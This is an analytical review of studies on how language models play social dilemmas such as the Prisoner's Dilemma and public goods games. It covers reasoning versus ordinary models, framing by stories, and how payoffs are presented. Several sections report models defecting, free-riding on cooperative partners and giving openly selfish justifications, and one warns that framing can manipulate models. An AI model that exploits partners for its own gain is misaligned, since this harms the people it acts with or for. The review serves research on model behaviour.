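A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, usually after its developer has trained it with rewards for solving problems this way. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared five reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same companies. For two of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, it compared the same model with thinking mode on and off.

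In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to put 100 points into a pool, which is doubled and divided equally, so a contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points. In the Dictator Game, the model decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. The table shows results from 100 runs of each game, and the result for the ordinary model or setting comes before the arrow.

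| Models | Cooperated in the Dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

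Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. Part of the fall in the Dilemma and the public goods game could come from better arithmetic, since keeping the points earns more in a single round. The Dictator Game needs no arithmetic. Its prompt includes the rule that the model keeps whatever it doesn't give away, and a model that fully understands this can still choose to share. Giving fell there too, so the reasoning models must have put more weight on their own points, at least in this setting.

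Li and Shirado also tested whether a model would punish a partner who had not returned its generosity. The model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, which would appeal to a player who wanted to finish ahead. All five reasoning versions did this less often than their ordinary counterparts. The rate fell from 13% with GPT-4o to 4% with o1, and from 96% to 57% when Qwen3-30B had thinking switched on. Giving less and punishing less is what one would expect from a player more concerned with its own total, rather than one trying to beat its partner.

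Li and Shirado suggested in an earlier version of the paper that reasoning methods might carry over a competitive approach from games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. If so, reasoning models should be more likely to give up points to reduce a partner's score. In this test they were less likely to do so, which fits self-interest better than competitiveness.

Li and Shirado also tested how written reasoning affects a single model, GPT-4o. They asked it to write a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. It contributed in 96% of runs with one step, which they treat as no reasoning, and in 33% with 15 steps. Most of the decline occurred by five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also made it much less cooperative.

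One of the five-step answers analysed the consequences of each choice, compared them, and then considered uncertainty and maximising self-interest. The prompt had only explained the rules and asked for a choice, whereas Lorè and Heydari's prompt asked for the highest possible score. A model that reasons in written steps can therefore adopt a goal the prompt did not give it, as well as calculate, and a drop in cooperation does not show which caused it.

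The cooperative choice was also always Option A. Li and Shirado say future work should randomise the order of the options, in case models favour one position. Position is unlikely to explain a change from 100% to 0% in the same model, but it could affect smaller differences such as Claude's.

### Reasoning models in repeated games

Keeping one's points may be the best choice in a single round but a poor strategy over many. When Li and Shirado had groups play ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o copies gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 copies gained 740. These totals appear to exclude the points players started with, since full cooperation would have added exactly 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 initially earned more by relying on GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less and the whole group did worse.

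*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a more complicated game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, receiving 20 tokens in each. The game multiplied their contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Before each round, every player chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without such sanctions.

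| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four ordinary models contributed more than all the reasoning models. The o1-mini groups earned 39.8 tokens per player per round, slightly less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or paid for sanctions. Players in these groups often gave openly selfish explanations. One argued that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because the group it had joined could not punish anyone.

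But written reasoning does not explain the difference between the two halves of this table, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to justify its decisions. The prompt for choosing a group also told every model to reason deeply. The ordinary models wrote out their reasons and still kept contributing.

The study comes closest to holding the model fixed when it compares o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 and then 12.6 at the highest. The high-effort result is weak evidence that more effort helps, because it comes from a single run in which players swung between contributing a lot and contributing almost nothing, but it is still hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation.

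### Separating training from written reasoning

A comparison between GPT-4o and o1 mixes three possible causes. OpenAI trained o1 to reason, o1 writes out reasoning before it answers, and the two models may differ in other ways, such as their training data or how their developers taught them to treat people. Li and Shirado assume that models from the same family share similar foundations, but they acknowledge that other differences may exist. Some of the tests above isolate one cause better than others:

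| Comparison | What changed | Game | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1 → 15 steps | Written reasoning | Public goods | 96% → 33% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | Written reasoning | Dilemma | 100% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Written reasoning | Dilemma | 100% → 96% |
| GPT-4o → *homo economicus* version | Training on calculations | Dilemma, replying to cooperation | 98% → 0% |
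| GPT-4o → *homo moralis* version | Training on calculations | Dilemma, replying to cooperation | 98% → 89% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | All three | Dilemma | 95% → 16% |

Written reasoning was enough to end cooperation in Qwen3-30B, but a similar switch to written reasoning barely affected Claude. The result therefore depends on what a model writes, which depends on its training. A model that has learned to give weight to the other player can reason at length and still cooperate.

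Li and Shirado tested two models with thinking switched on and off, but both had already gone through reasoning training, so the results don't show what that training does. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare copies of one model from before and after the training, asking both for an immediate answer and then for written reasoning. None of these studies made that comparison.

Lu and colleagues' results show only that training on worked calculations can change a model's immediate answers. The models they trained learned to copy supplied answers, whereas reasoning models learn mostly from rewards for solving problems. o3-mini almost never cooperated in their tests, but this could be due to its reasoning training, the reasoning it does before answering, or something else about the model.

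### Results from 2026

Results from newer comparisons are less uniform. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes three pairs of models with and without thinking: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Thinking improved play in all three pairs on two tests of strategic depth, which reward players for anticipating several steps of another player's reasoning. Its effect on cooperation varied. Gemini hardly changed, and R1 cooperated more than V3.

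The DeepSeek models ranked in the opposite order in Li and Shirado's study, though the gap in the Dilemma was only 3% against 0%. In the newer study, models also played against strategies ranging from constant cooperation to constant defection, some of which reward cooperation over several rounds. A model that calculates well may cooperate with a partner that rewards cooperation for selfish reasons.

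*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found this kind of adjustment in three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. They cooperated about 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one, and responded more strongly to the partner's strategy than the study's ordinary models did.

A high cooperation rate in an ordinary model may be weak evidence of how the model judges its partner. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), three open models that answered without written reasoning cooperated almost 100% of the time in the Dilemma, whether they saw 80 earlier rounds or none. If reasoning lowers such a rate, the model may be losing a fixed habit rather than a considered preference for helping.

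*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* provides the most direct evidence about the Delight. The reasoning models cooperated every time in every condition, while the ordinary models did not always cooperate. Each model was run only once per condition, and other differences between the reasoning and ordinary models could again explain the result. Still, if the reasoning models had acquired a general preference for defecting or for beating their partners, they should have defected at least sometimes. Their explanations often included calculations that described the payoffs correctly, which suggests that they cooperated because they understood the game.

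That benefit depends on getting the calculation right. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa-2 misread the payoffs when they explained their defections to Lorè and Heydari. A small model that makes the same mistake could write out many steps and still defect.

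## The same payoffs in different social settings

A model that reads the payoffs correctly may still choose differently when the story around them changes. People do too, and experiments on them suggest an explanation that may also apply to models.

### Names that change how people play

In 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play several rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They called it the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. American college students took part in one experiment and Israeli pilots in another. Players cooperated more often in the Community Game, and the difference appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen how the other player behaved.

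Liberman, Samuels and Ross found that the game's name affected players' choices much more than the people predicting those choices expected, and that players' reputations didn't indicate who would cooperate. Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), which describes a classroom exercise based on the experiment, adds that most players of the Wall Street version ended with fewer points, both individually and together.

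The name could have changed what players wanted or what they expected the other player to do. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* reviews several such experiments and notes that the names also seem to have affected players' beliefs about whether the other player would cooperate. Expecting the other player to cooperate gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate in the Dilemma, but it does give one to a conditional cooperator, who wants to cooperate as long as the other player does.

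In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested whether a game's name changes how much people want to cooperate or what they expect the other player to do. People cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma called the Community Game than in the same game called the Stock Market Game. The difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own action, and when the players moved one after the other. A player who moves second already knows what the first player did, so the name can't change their beliefs about that choice. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in these versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that names affect people's beliefs and help them coordinate.

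Later results are less consistent. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed effects of framing in public goods games and finds that both preferences and beliefs predict how much people cooperate. The effect can also reverse. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), which used a repeated game with first and second movers, average contributions were higher under the Wall Street name, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), in *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, report that contributions were lower when the Community name appeared with the neutral titles "first mover" and "second mover", mainly because first movers gave less.

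Even for people, the effect of a game's name depends on what players think it implies about each other. These beliefs explain more of these results than a sudden wish to be kind does.

### Three models in five settings

Lorè and Heydari cited the Wall Street experiment as a reason to test whether stories affect language models. They collected 6,000 choices from each of three models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. All three are now several generations old, so the results describe how language models played in 2023.

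Lorè and Heydari used dominance analysis to compare the influence of the games and the settings. They fitted a regression that predicts whether a model cooperates from nine yes-or-no variables, one for each game and each setting. They then refitted it with every combination of those variables and measured how much adding each variable improved the fit on average.

Suppose there are two variables, and the fit is 0.40 with only the game, 0.10 with only the setting and 0.60 with both. The game adds 0.40 by itself and 0.50 when added to the setting, so its average contribution is 0.45. The setting adds 0.10 by itself and 0.20 when added to the game, so its average contribution is 0.15. The two contributions add up to the full 0.60.

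The table adds up the published contributions for each model:

| Model | Four games | Friends setting | Other four settings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.631 | 0.161 | 0.085 | 0.877 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.225 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.457 |

Lorè and Heydari conclude that the setting affects GPT-3.5's choices more than the game does, while the game has more effect on GPT-4's choices and, to a lesser extent, on LLaMa-2's. But GPT-3.5's total is only about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means that game and setting don't help predict a model's choices and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. The setting affected GPT-3.5 more than the game did, but neither had much effect, and most of the variation in its answers was probably random.

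Whether the game or the setting mattered more to LLaMa-2's choices depends on how their contributions are combined. Lorè and Heydari averaged the contributions across four games and across five settings, which puts the games slightly ahead (0.056 against 0.046). Adding the contributions instead puts the settings slightly ahead (0.232 against 0.225). The safer conclusion is that the two mattered about equally. GPT-4's choices did depend mostly on the game, and nearly two thirds of the settings' influence on it came from the friends setting alone.

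GPT-3.5 usually defected. It cooperated most with friends and at the summit of heads of state, and least in the business and environmental settings. Its choices in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt were close to the randomised equilibrium, in which players defect five times in six, but a model that usually defects will be close to that rate even without any strategic reasoning.

GPT-4 always or almost always cooperated with friends, even in the Dilemma. In the other settings, it mostly defected in the Dilemma and Snowdrift and cooperated in the Stag Hunt and the Delight. The environmental setting made it somewhat more cooperative in the Dilemma, but much less so than the friends setting did.

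LLaMa-2's choices varied more. When it played a head of state, chief executive or team-mate, it cooperated at a different rate in each of the four games, most in the Prisoner's Delight and least in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With friends it cooperated more overall, but its rates in the Prisoner's Delight and the Stag Hunt were statistically indistinguishable, as were its rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift.

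The comparison between heads of state and chief executives is especially useful because the two stories differ only in the roles and the meaning of the points. LLaMa-2 still defected significantly more often as a chief executive than as a head of state in Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and the Delight, and GPT-3.5 also tended to cooperate less in the business story. People may respond similarly. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment in which players cooperated more when they thought the game represented international negotiations than when they thought it represented economic bargaining.

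In the Delight, cooperating is the dominant strategy, so the story should make no difference. GPT-4 cooperated in every setting. GPT-3.5 defected often in all five, including the one with friends. LLaMa-2 usually cooperated but defected more often in the business story.

### A single meeting as a reason to cooperate

When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain why it cooperated with a friend in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one reason it gave was that the players would meet only once. Game theorists usually treat a single meeting as a reason to defect, because the other player can't retaliate later. GPT-4's explanation described the choice as a single but significant sign of the trust between the friends, with no later opportunity to adjust. Lorè and Heydari read this as concern about a reputation that the model could not repair once lost.

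The argument makes sense between real friends, who would see each other again after the game even though the prompt rules out another round. GPT-4 also wrote that it would regret mutual defection and that the friendship would be worth more than the points it might lose.

That last step is harder to defend. The points in this story already include the value of the friendship, so a model that gives up points for the friendship's sake counts that value twice. But the story ends with an instruction to seek the most harmonious outcome, while the instruction in the message with the payoffs is to get the highest score. GPT-4 may have just followed the instruction to seek harmony.

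Lorè and Heydari warn against assuming that such explanations match what happens inside a model. They first collected the choices without explanations, then asked for reasons in only a few cases. The explanation shows that GPT-4 could produce an argument for cooperating with a friend, but that argument may not have caused the choice.

### Thousands of stories around one Dilemma

Five fixed stories are a small sample, and a few words in any of them could have had an odd effect. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used a language model to write new ones. The stories all had the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) but varied in topic, the relationship between the players, and whether the world was real or imaginary. The study used 100 stories for each combination of ten topics, three relationships and two kinds of world, for a total of 6,000.

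Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, wrote the stories in batches of ten. To avoid repetition, Robinson and Burden gave it one-line summaries of the earlier stories and asked for something different. They also told it to describe the outcomes without stating the payoff table. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then read each story, chose between decisions A and B, and explained why. Each model received every story twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time.

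The first three rows below give cooperation rates by relationship, and the last three give rates for selected topics. Claude's rate with enemies is recalculated from its other averages.

| Stories | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 72% | 65% | 54% |
| Neutral acquaintances | 61% | 53% | 49% |
| Enemies | 44% | about 47% | 40% |
| Global politics, 21st century | 70% | 74% | 75% |
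| US business | 43% | 38% | 30% |
| Sporting events | 50% | 44% | 26% |

All three models cooperated more with allies than with enemies, by 28 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama. The topic had a larger effect on Llama than this distinction did, with a cooperation rate 49 points higher in modern global politics than in sport.

GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of stories on average, whether they were set in the real world or an imaginary one, but this average hides a large difference in stories about allies in fifth-century politics. In those, its rate was 98% in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. The other two models showed a similar drop, and Robinson and Burden do not know why.

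The models often disagreed about the same story. All three made the same choice, usually to cooperate, in 88% of stories where the players were allies in 21st-century politics, but they agreed in only 43% of those with allies in 20th-century politics. Swapping the letters changed the decision in 15% of cases for Claude and Llama and 21% for GPT-4o, so some of the inconsistency was unrelated to the stories. Even so, a simple statistical model predicted 70% to 74% of choices from the topic, relationship, kind of world and order of the options.

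The published examples cast doubt on Robinson and Burden's assumption that the underlying game is the same throughout. In one, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden each decide whether to endorse a candidate in the 2020 US election. Mutual endorsement, the cooperative outcome, brings both moderate satisfaction. A leader who endorses alone suffers, but the story describes no benefit for the one who stays neutral. Without that temptation to defect, the game isn't clearly a Prisoner's Dilemma. A reader could reasonably take it for a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice when the other player is likely to cooperate.

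Another example puts Rafael Nadal and Stefanos Tsitsipas on opposite sides of a tennis match, where cooperating means playing defensively and defecting means attacking. Attacking works well against a defensive opponent, as defecting against a cooperator does in the Dilemma. But tennis players are supposed to beat each other, so a model that defects here may understand the situation correctly. Some of the differences between topics may therefore arise because the stories describe different games. Chan and colleagues met the same problem when they asked people to judge whether written scenarios fitted a particular game.

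Robinson and Burden found that a model's choices varied just as much when its explanation named the Prisoner's Dilemma. Telling models that the story is a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore might not make their choices more consistent.

### The same vote in two wordings

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by changing only the wording. It presented 82 models from 11 families with a vote in which everyone chooses A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B survive only if at least half of the voters choose B.

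The first prompt described what would happen to the model itself. It would survive if it chose A, and die if it chose B and fewer than half of the others also chose B. The second prompt described what would happen to groups. If more than half chose A, those who chose B would die, and if more than half chose B, everyone would survive. The rules are the same, except that the second prompt doesn't cover an exact tie.

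Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with the temperature set to 0.1 so that its answers varied little. With the first wording, the models chose B in 4.3% of runs. With the second they chose it in 68.8%. The families differed widely:

| Family (number of models) | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, group wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Llama (7) | 0% | 85% |
| Doubao (4) | 0% | 84% |
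| Kimi (3) | 0% | 80% |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 71% |
| GPT (18) | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen (15) | 5% | 71% |
| Grok (3) | 3% | 68% |
| GLM (8) | 4% | 46% |
| Gemini (4) | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek (3) | 25% | 35% |

These percentages count refusals and unclear answers as not choosing B, which makes Claude look less sensitive to the wording than it was. When Claude models gave a clear answer, they chose A in all 210 runs with the first wording and B in all 200 runs with the second.

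DeepSeek was the only family without a statistically significant change, but that result comes from three models. Twenty nearly identical answers from one model carry much less information than 20 answers from different models. The same caution applies to Mistral, Grok and Kimi. The overall shift is too large and widespread for this limitation to explain it.

The effect was smaller in runs with visible reasoning, where choices of B rose from 0.3% to 25.4%. In runs without it, they rose from 5.4% to 81.1%. Wang and Zhang call this analysis exploratory. It doesn't compare the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so differences between the models could account for some of the gap.

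Wang and Zhang describe B as the cooperative choice, but it differs from cooperating in the Dilemma because everyone survives if everyone chooses A. The group therefore gains from B only if some people choose it anyway. A voter who cares only about surviving should choose A, but one who wants to save others has a reason to choose B if enough other voters seem likely to choose it too.

A voter's expectations about the others are therefore central, as they were in the human experiments. The sentence about everyone surviving might suggest that most people will choose B. If all voters read the same prompt, its wording could even help them coordinate, which is how Ellingsen and colleagues explain the effect of a game's name. But the prompts give no information about what the others read. Wang and Zhang also did not ask the models how they expected others to vote, so a change in expectations is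 only one possible explanation. The models may instead have chosen whichever option the wording made sound safer or kinder.

### When it is reasonable to respond to a story

On a strict reading, all these shifts are errors, because the incentives stay the same. They could be harmful, because anyone who writes the prompt can choose the story. Lorè and Heydari warn that clever framing could manipulate these models, and that a model may not recognise an opponent's choice of framing as a strategic move.

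But a story may contain information that the table leaves out. A friend is more likely to cooperate than an enemy, and betraying a friend has consequences after the game. A model that ignored such information would give poor advice. Lorè and Heydari call sensitivity to context a shortfall in game-theoretic rationality, but they also warn against treating every departure from equilibrium as irrational. They suggest that the models may have a "context-informed theory of mind".

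Comparing the four games helps test how far beliefs about the other player can explain the results. If a player cares only about its own points, believing that the other player is more likely to cooperate is a reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt but a reason to defect in Snowdrift. Yet all three models in the 2023 study tended to cooperate more with friends whichever game they played, and GPT-4 did so even in Snowdrift. Self-interested players who only expected more cooperation from friends could not produce that pattern.

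A conditional cooperator fits the results better. Suppose, as an invented example, that a player values mutual cooperation at 8 points more than the table gives. Its gain from cooperating changes as follows:

| Game | Own points only | With 8 extra points for mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 − 4q: never cooperate | −1 + 4q: cooperate if q is above 1/4 |
| Snowdrift | 1 − 6q: cooperate if q is below 1/6 | 1 + 2q: always cooperate |
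| Stag Hunt | 6q − 1: cooperate if q is above 1/6 | 14q − 1: cooperate if q is above 1/14 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 1 + 4q: always cooperate | 1 + 12q: always cooperate |

This player could sensibly cooperate with a friend in the Dilemma and defect against a stranger without changing what it values. GPT-4's choices with friends fit this description, but they would also fit a player who cares more about friends, or one who responds to the word "friend" without thinking about the other player.

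In the Delight, however, cooperation is the better choice in both columns for every value of q, so a story that makes the other player seem less trustworthy does not justify defection. The Delight is therefore a stricter test of sensitivity to stories than the Dilemma. If a model's cooperation rate in the Delight differs between two settings, the model must be choosing the worse action some of the time in at least one of them.

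Mistrust alone does not justify defecting in the Delight. A player might defect to punish a partner it expects to defect, but in a one-shot game it would be punishing a defection it had not yet seen. Alternatively, the story might imply a benefit from defecting that the table omits. That benefit would have to be worth more than 1 + 4q points, which is close to 5 if the partner is likely to cooperate.

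Competition for promotion might suggest such a benefit to a team-mate, but the business story suggests none, because each chief executive wants only the largest profit for their own firm. LLaMa-2's additional defections in the business setting were therefore mistakes even if one accepts everything in the story, as were GPT-3.5's defections against a friend.

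## How the incentives are presented

A player can learn something about its partner from the story around a game, but usually not from the way a prompt displays the payoffs. If a model's choices change because the prompt lists the options in another order or multiplies every payoff by ten, the change is unlikely to come from a belief about the other player.

### Stories with and without numbers

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared stories that only imply their payoffs with stories that also state them as numbers. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that depend on the choices of several parties, matched each one with the games it might fit, and wrote a story for each match. The model then graded each story for realism and for fit with the intended game, and they kept the 1,535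 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. These include 490 Dilemmas, 379 Snowdrift games (which they call Chicken) and 317 Stag Hunts.

Two of the researchers read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs and chose the same game as each other for 26 of them. This is more encouraging than the high error rates Chan and colleagues found, but it does not show whether the two readers agreed with GPT-5.1.

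In one Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The text ranks the outcomes in words, calling accepting limits alone "by far my worst case" and building weapons alone "my best outcome". The model advises each player separately, and the story counts as a success only if the combined advice produces the largest total payoff, which in the Dilemma means advising both players to cooperate. This measure is strict because a model that advises cooperation in 80% of its answers, independently each time, would succeed in only 64% of stories.

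Claude 4.5 Opus advised both players to cooperate in 98% of the Dilemma stories, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%. The average across 15 models was 47%.

Cobben and colleagues then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. Averaged over 14 models and the Dilemma and Snowdrift games, the share of outcomes with the largest total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points, and the share that were Nash equilibria rose by 7.7 points. The rise in Nash equilibria does not simply reflect more defection, because the equilibria counted in Snowdrift pair a defector with a cooperator.

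The models also varied widely around the average. Total-payoff success fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Removing the story had a much larger effect. When the prompt contained only a payoff table and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", the models reached mutual defection in 91% of the 490 Dilemmas on average. The table below gives results for some of the models, with the figures for the payoff-only prompt recalculated from the published changes.

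| Model | Both cooperate, story only | Both cooperate, bare payoffs | Both defect, bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 100% |

If every remaining outcome paired one cooperator with one defector, the 14 models cooperated in about 60% of their individual answers when given the stories and about 6% when given only the payoffs.

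The change probably wasn't mainly due to the numbers helping the models understand which game they were playing, though they could have helped. The stories already rank the outcomes, and GPT-5.1 identified the right type of game in 96.5% of cases when asked. Yet its model family shifted strongly when numbers appeared.

A better explanation for the bare-payoff result is that the stories involve people who aren't in the payoff table. In one story, an arms race endangers civilians, and in another, psychiatrists endanger patients by hurrying them into a drug trial. A model that weighs harm to bystanders may be more likely to cooperate in the story than when only two players and their points remain. Removing the story therefore changes what is at stake as well as how the prompt presents it.

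Adding numbers to a story is a cleaner test because it keeps the civilians and patients. Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. In their results, written reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 points more common when the outcome failed to maximise the total. This fits their suggestion, but a model that was going to defect anyway might also explain its choice that way. Numbers alone need not have this effect, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept cooperating when they were added to the story and stopped only when the story was removed.

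### Bare payoffs in a game like the Delight

Cobben and colleagues also included 28 scenarios of a game they call No Conflict, in which one action is best for each player and for both together. The Delight fits this description, as do games in which a lone cooperator earns more than a lone defector. In those games, even a rival would cooperate.

Nearly every model chose the best action for both players in nearly every No Conflict story, and 13 of the 14 models still did so when given only the payoffs. Most of those 13 defected in almost every Dilemma presented this way, so they could tell the two games apart from the numbers. Lore and colleagues' student, by contrast, cooperated about equally often in the Dilemma and the Delight.

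The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, which never chose the best action for both players once the story was removed. A recalculation of its scores in the other games without a story suggests that it was repeating one answer, rather than showing an extreme case of the defection that Lore and colleagues reported. It defected for both players in every Dilemma, chose the safe option for both in 99% of Stag Hunts, and gave both players the same answer in every game where they only had to match. A model that always answered "Action B" would produce this pattern if the tables usually listed the cooperative action first.

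Llama 3.2 3B also identified the type of game correctly only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the six types. Its "defection" in No Conflict is therefore poor evidence that it was playing to beat anyone, and it may not have compared the payoffs at all.

### The order of the options

Cobben and colleagues tested the effect of option order only in their Coordination scenarios, where two players must choose the same option and it doesn't matter which. When each of 11 models played against itself, with payoffs stated and the options in their default order, the two players chose the same option in 85% of games on average. Shuffling the options lowered this by 10.5 percentage points. A model that always took the first option would match itself every time if both players saw the same list, but only half the time if each player's list were shuffled separately.

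GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, close to chance. Qwen3 30B fell the most, by 21 points, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell by 3 to 6 points.

Choosing the first option can be a sensible way to coordinate without communicating. In one published answer, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended a technical standard called Alpha because it came first in the alphabet and in the text, and the other player could be expected to notice this too. In the Dilemma or the Delight, however, an option's position gives no reason to choose it, so the same habit would produce errors. The evidence for those errors comes from other studies. In one, Tennant and colleagues' selfish model cooperated after they reversed both the rows and the columns of its payoff table.

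### Multiplying every payoff

Enlarging all the payoffs in proportion leaves the better action unchanged. If every payoff is multiplied by a positive number λ, the gain from cooperating becomes

λ × [q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)]

The part in brackets is the same as before, so the gain keeps its sign for every q, as it did when Lore and colleagues doubled the payoffs. A player who gives each of its partner's points a fixed weight, whether out of kindness or rivalry, should also make the same choice at every scale. When λ is 10, cooperating saves the partner ten times as much, but the player also gives up ten times as much.

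*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt expressed the payoffs as penalties, which players had to keep as low as possible. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The first version of the study, from January 2026, multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10.

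GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large each played ten rounds against copies of themselves. The prompts stated when the game would end and described each player as either cooperative or selfish. All three models cooperated more at payoff scales of 1 and 10 than at 0.1. Cooperation rose by about 25 percentage points for Claude, more for GPT-4o, and only slightly for Mistral.

Huynh and colleagues later revised the study, and the new results no longer support a general rise. They used newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, and ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000. Scale affected every model's cooperation rate, but in different directions, and the largest changes occurred at or below a scale of 1. To test whether chance could explain these differences, they shuffled the scale labels among matched games 10,000 times. They rarely or never found differences as large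 in the shuffled data.

### What the strategy labels measure

Huynh and colleagues also wanted to know what kind of player each model resembled. They compared its moves with four simple strategies, each of which depends only on the previous round:

| Strategy | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate whatever happened |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect whatever happened |
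| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Copy the partner's last move |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Repeat one's own last move if the partner cooperated, otherwise switch |

In the first version, the software looked for players whose moves fitted a rule exactly. It passed less clear cases to a neural network trained on 10,000 simulated players, some of whom made occasional errors. The network identified about 98% of simulated players correctly. Huynh and colleagues kept the 81% of language-model players that the software classified with at least 90% confidence.

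A high score on simulated players doesn't show that a language model follows one of these rules. The software had to choose among four strategies, and several can produce the same moves. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, each fits every strategy in the table except "always defect". About a quarter of the players kept for analysis fitted more than one strategy and were counted once under each.

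This makes defection look rarer than it was. Suppose half of all players always defect and the other half always cooperate with one another. Each cooperator receives three labels and each defector one, so "always defect" makes up only 25% of the labels. In the first version, the share of "always defect" labels fell from about 39% at the smallest scale to about 18% at the largest. The cooperation rates, which don't depend on the labels, support the direction of this change, but its size is less reliable.

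### The evolutionary comparison

Huynh and colleagues compared these shares with a mathematical model of 100 players who copy more successful strategies. At the smallest scale, it predicted that 38% would always defect, close to the language models' 39%. At the largest scale, it predicted 97%, while the language models' share was 18%.

This prediction is easy to mistake for what rational players would do. A rational, self-interested player in a Dilemma with a known end should defect at every scale. The evolutionary model responds to scale because of its rule for copying. The chance that one player copies another is

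1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × difference in average payoff))

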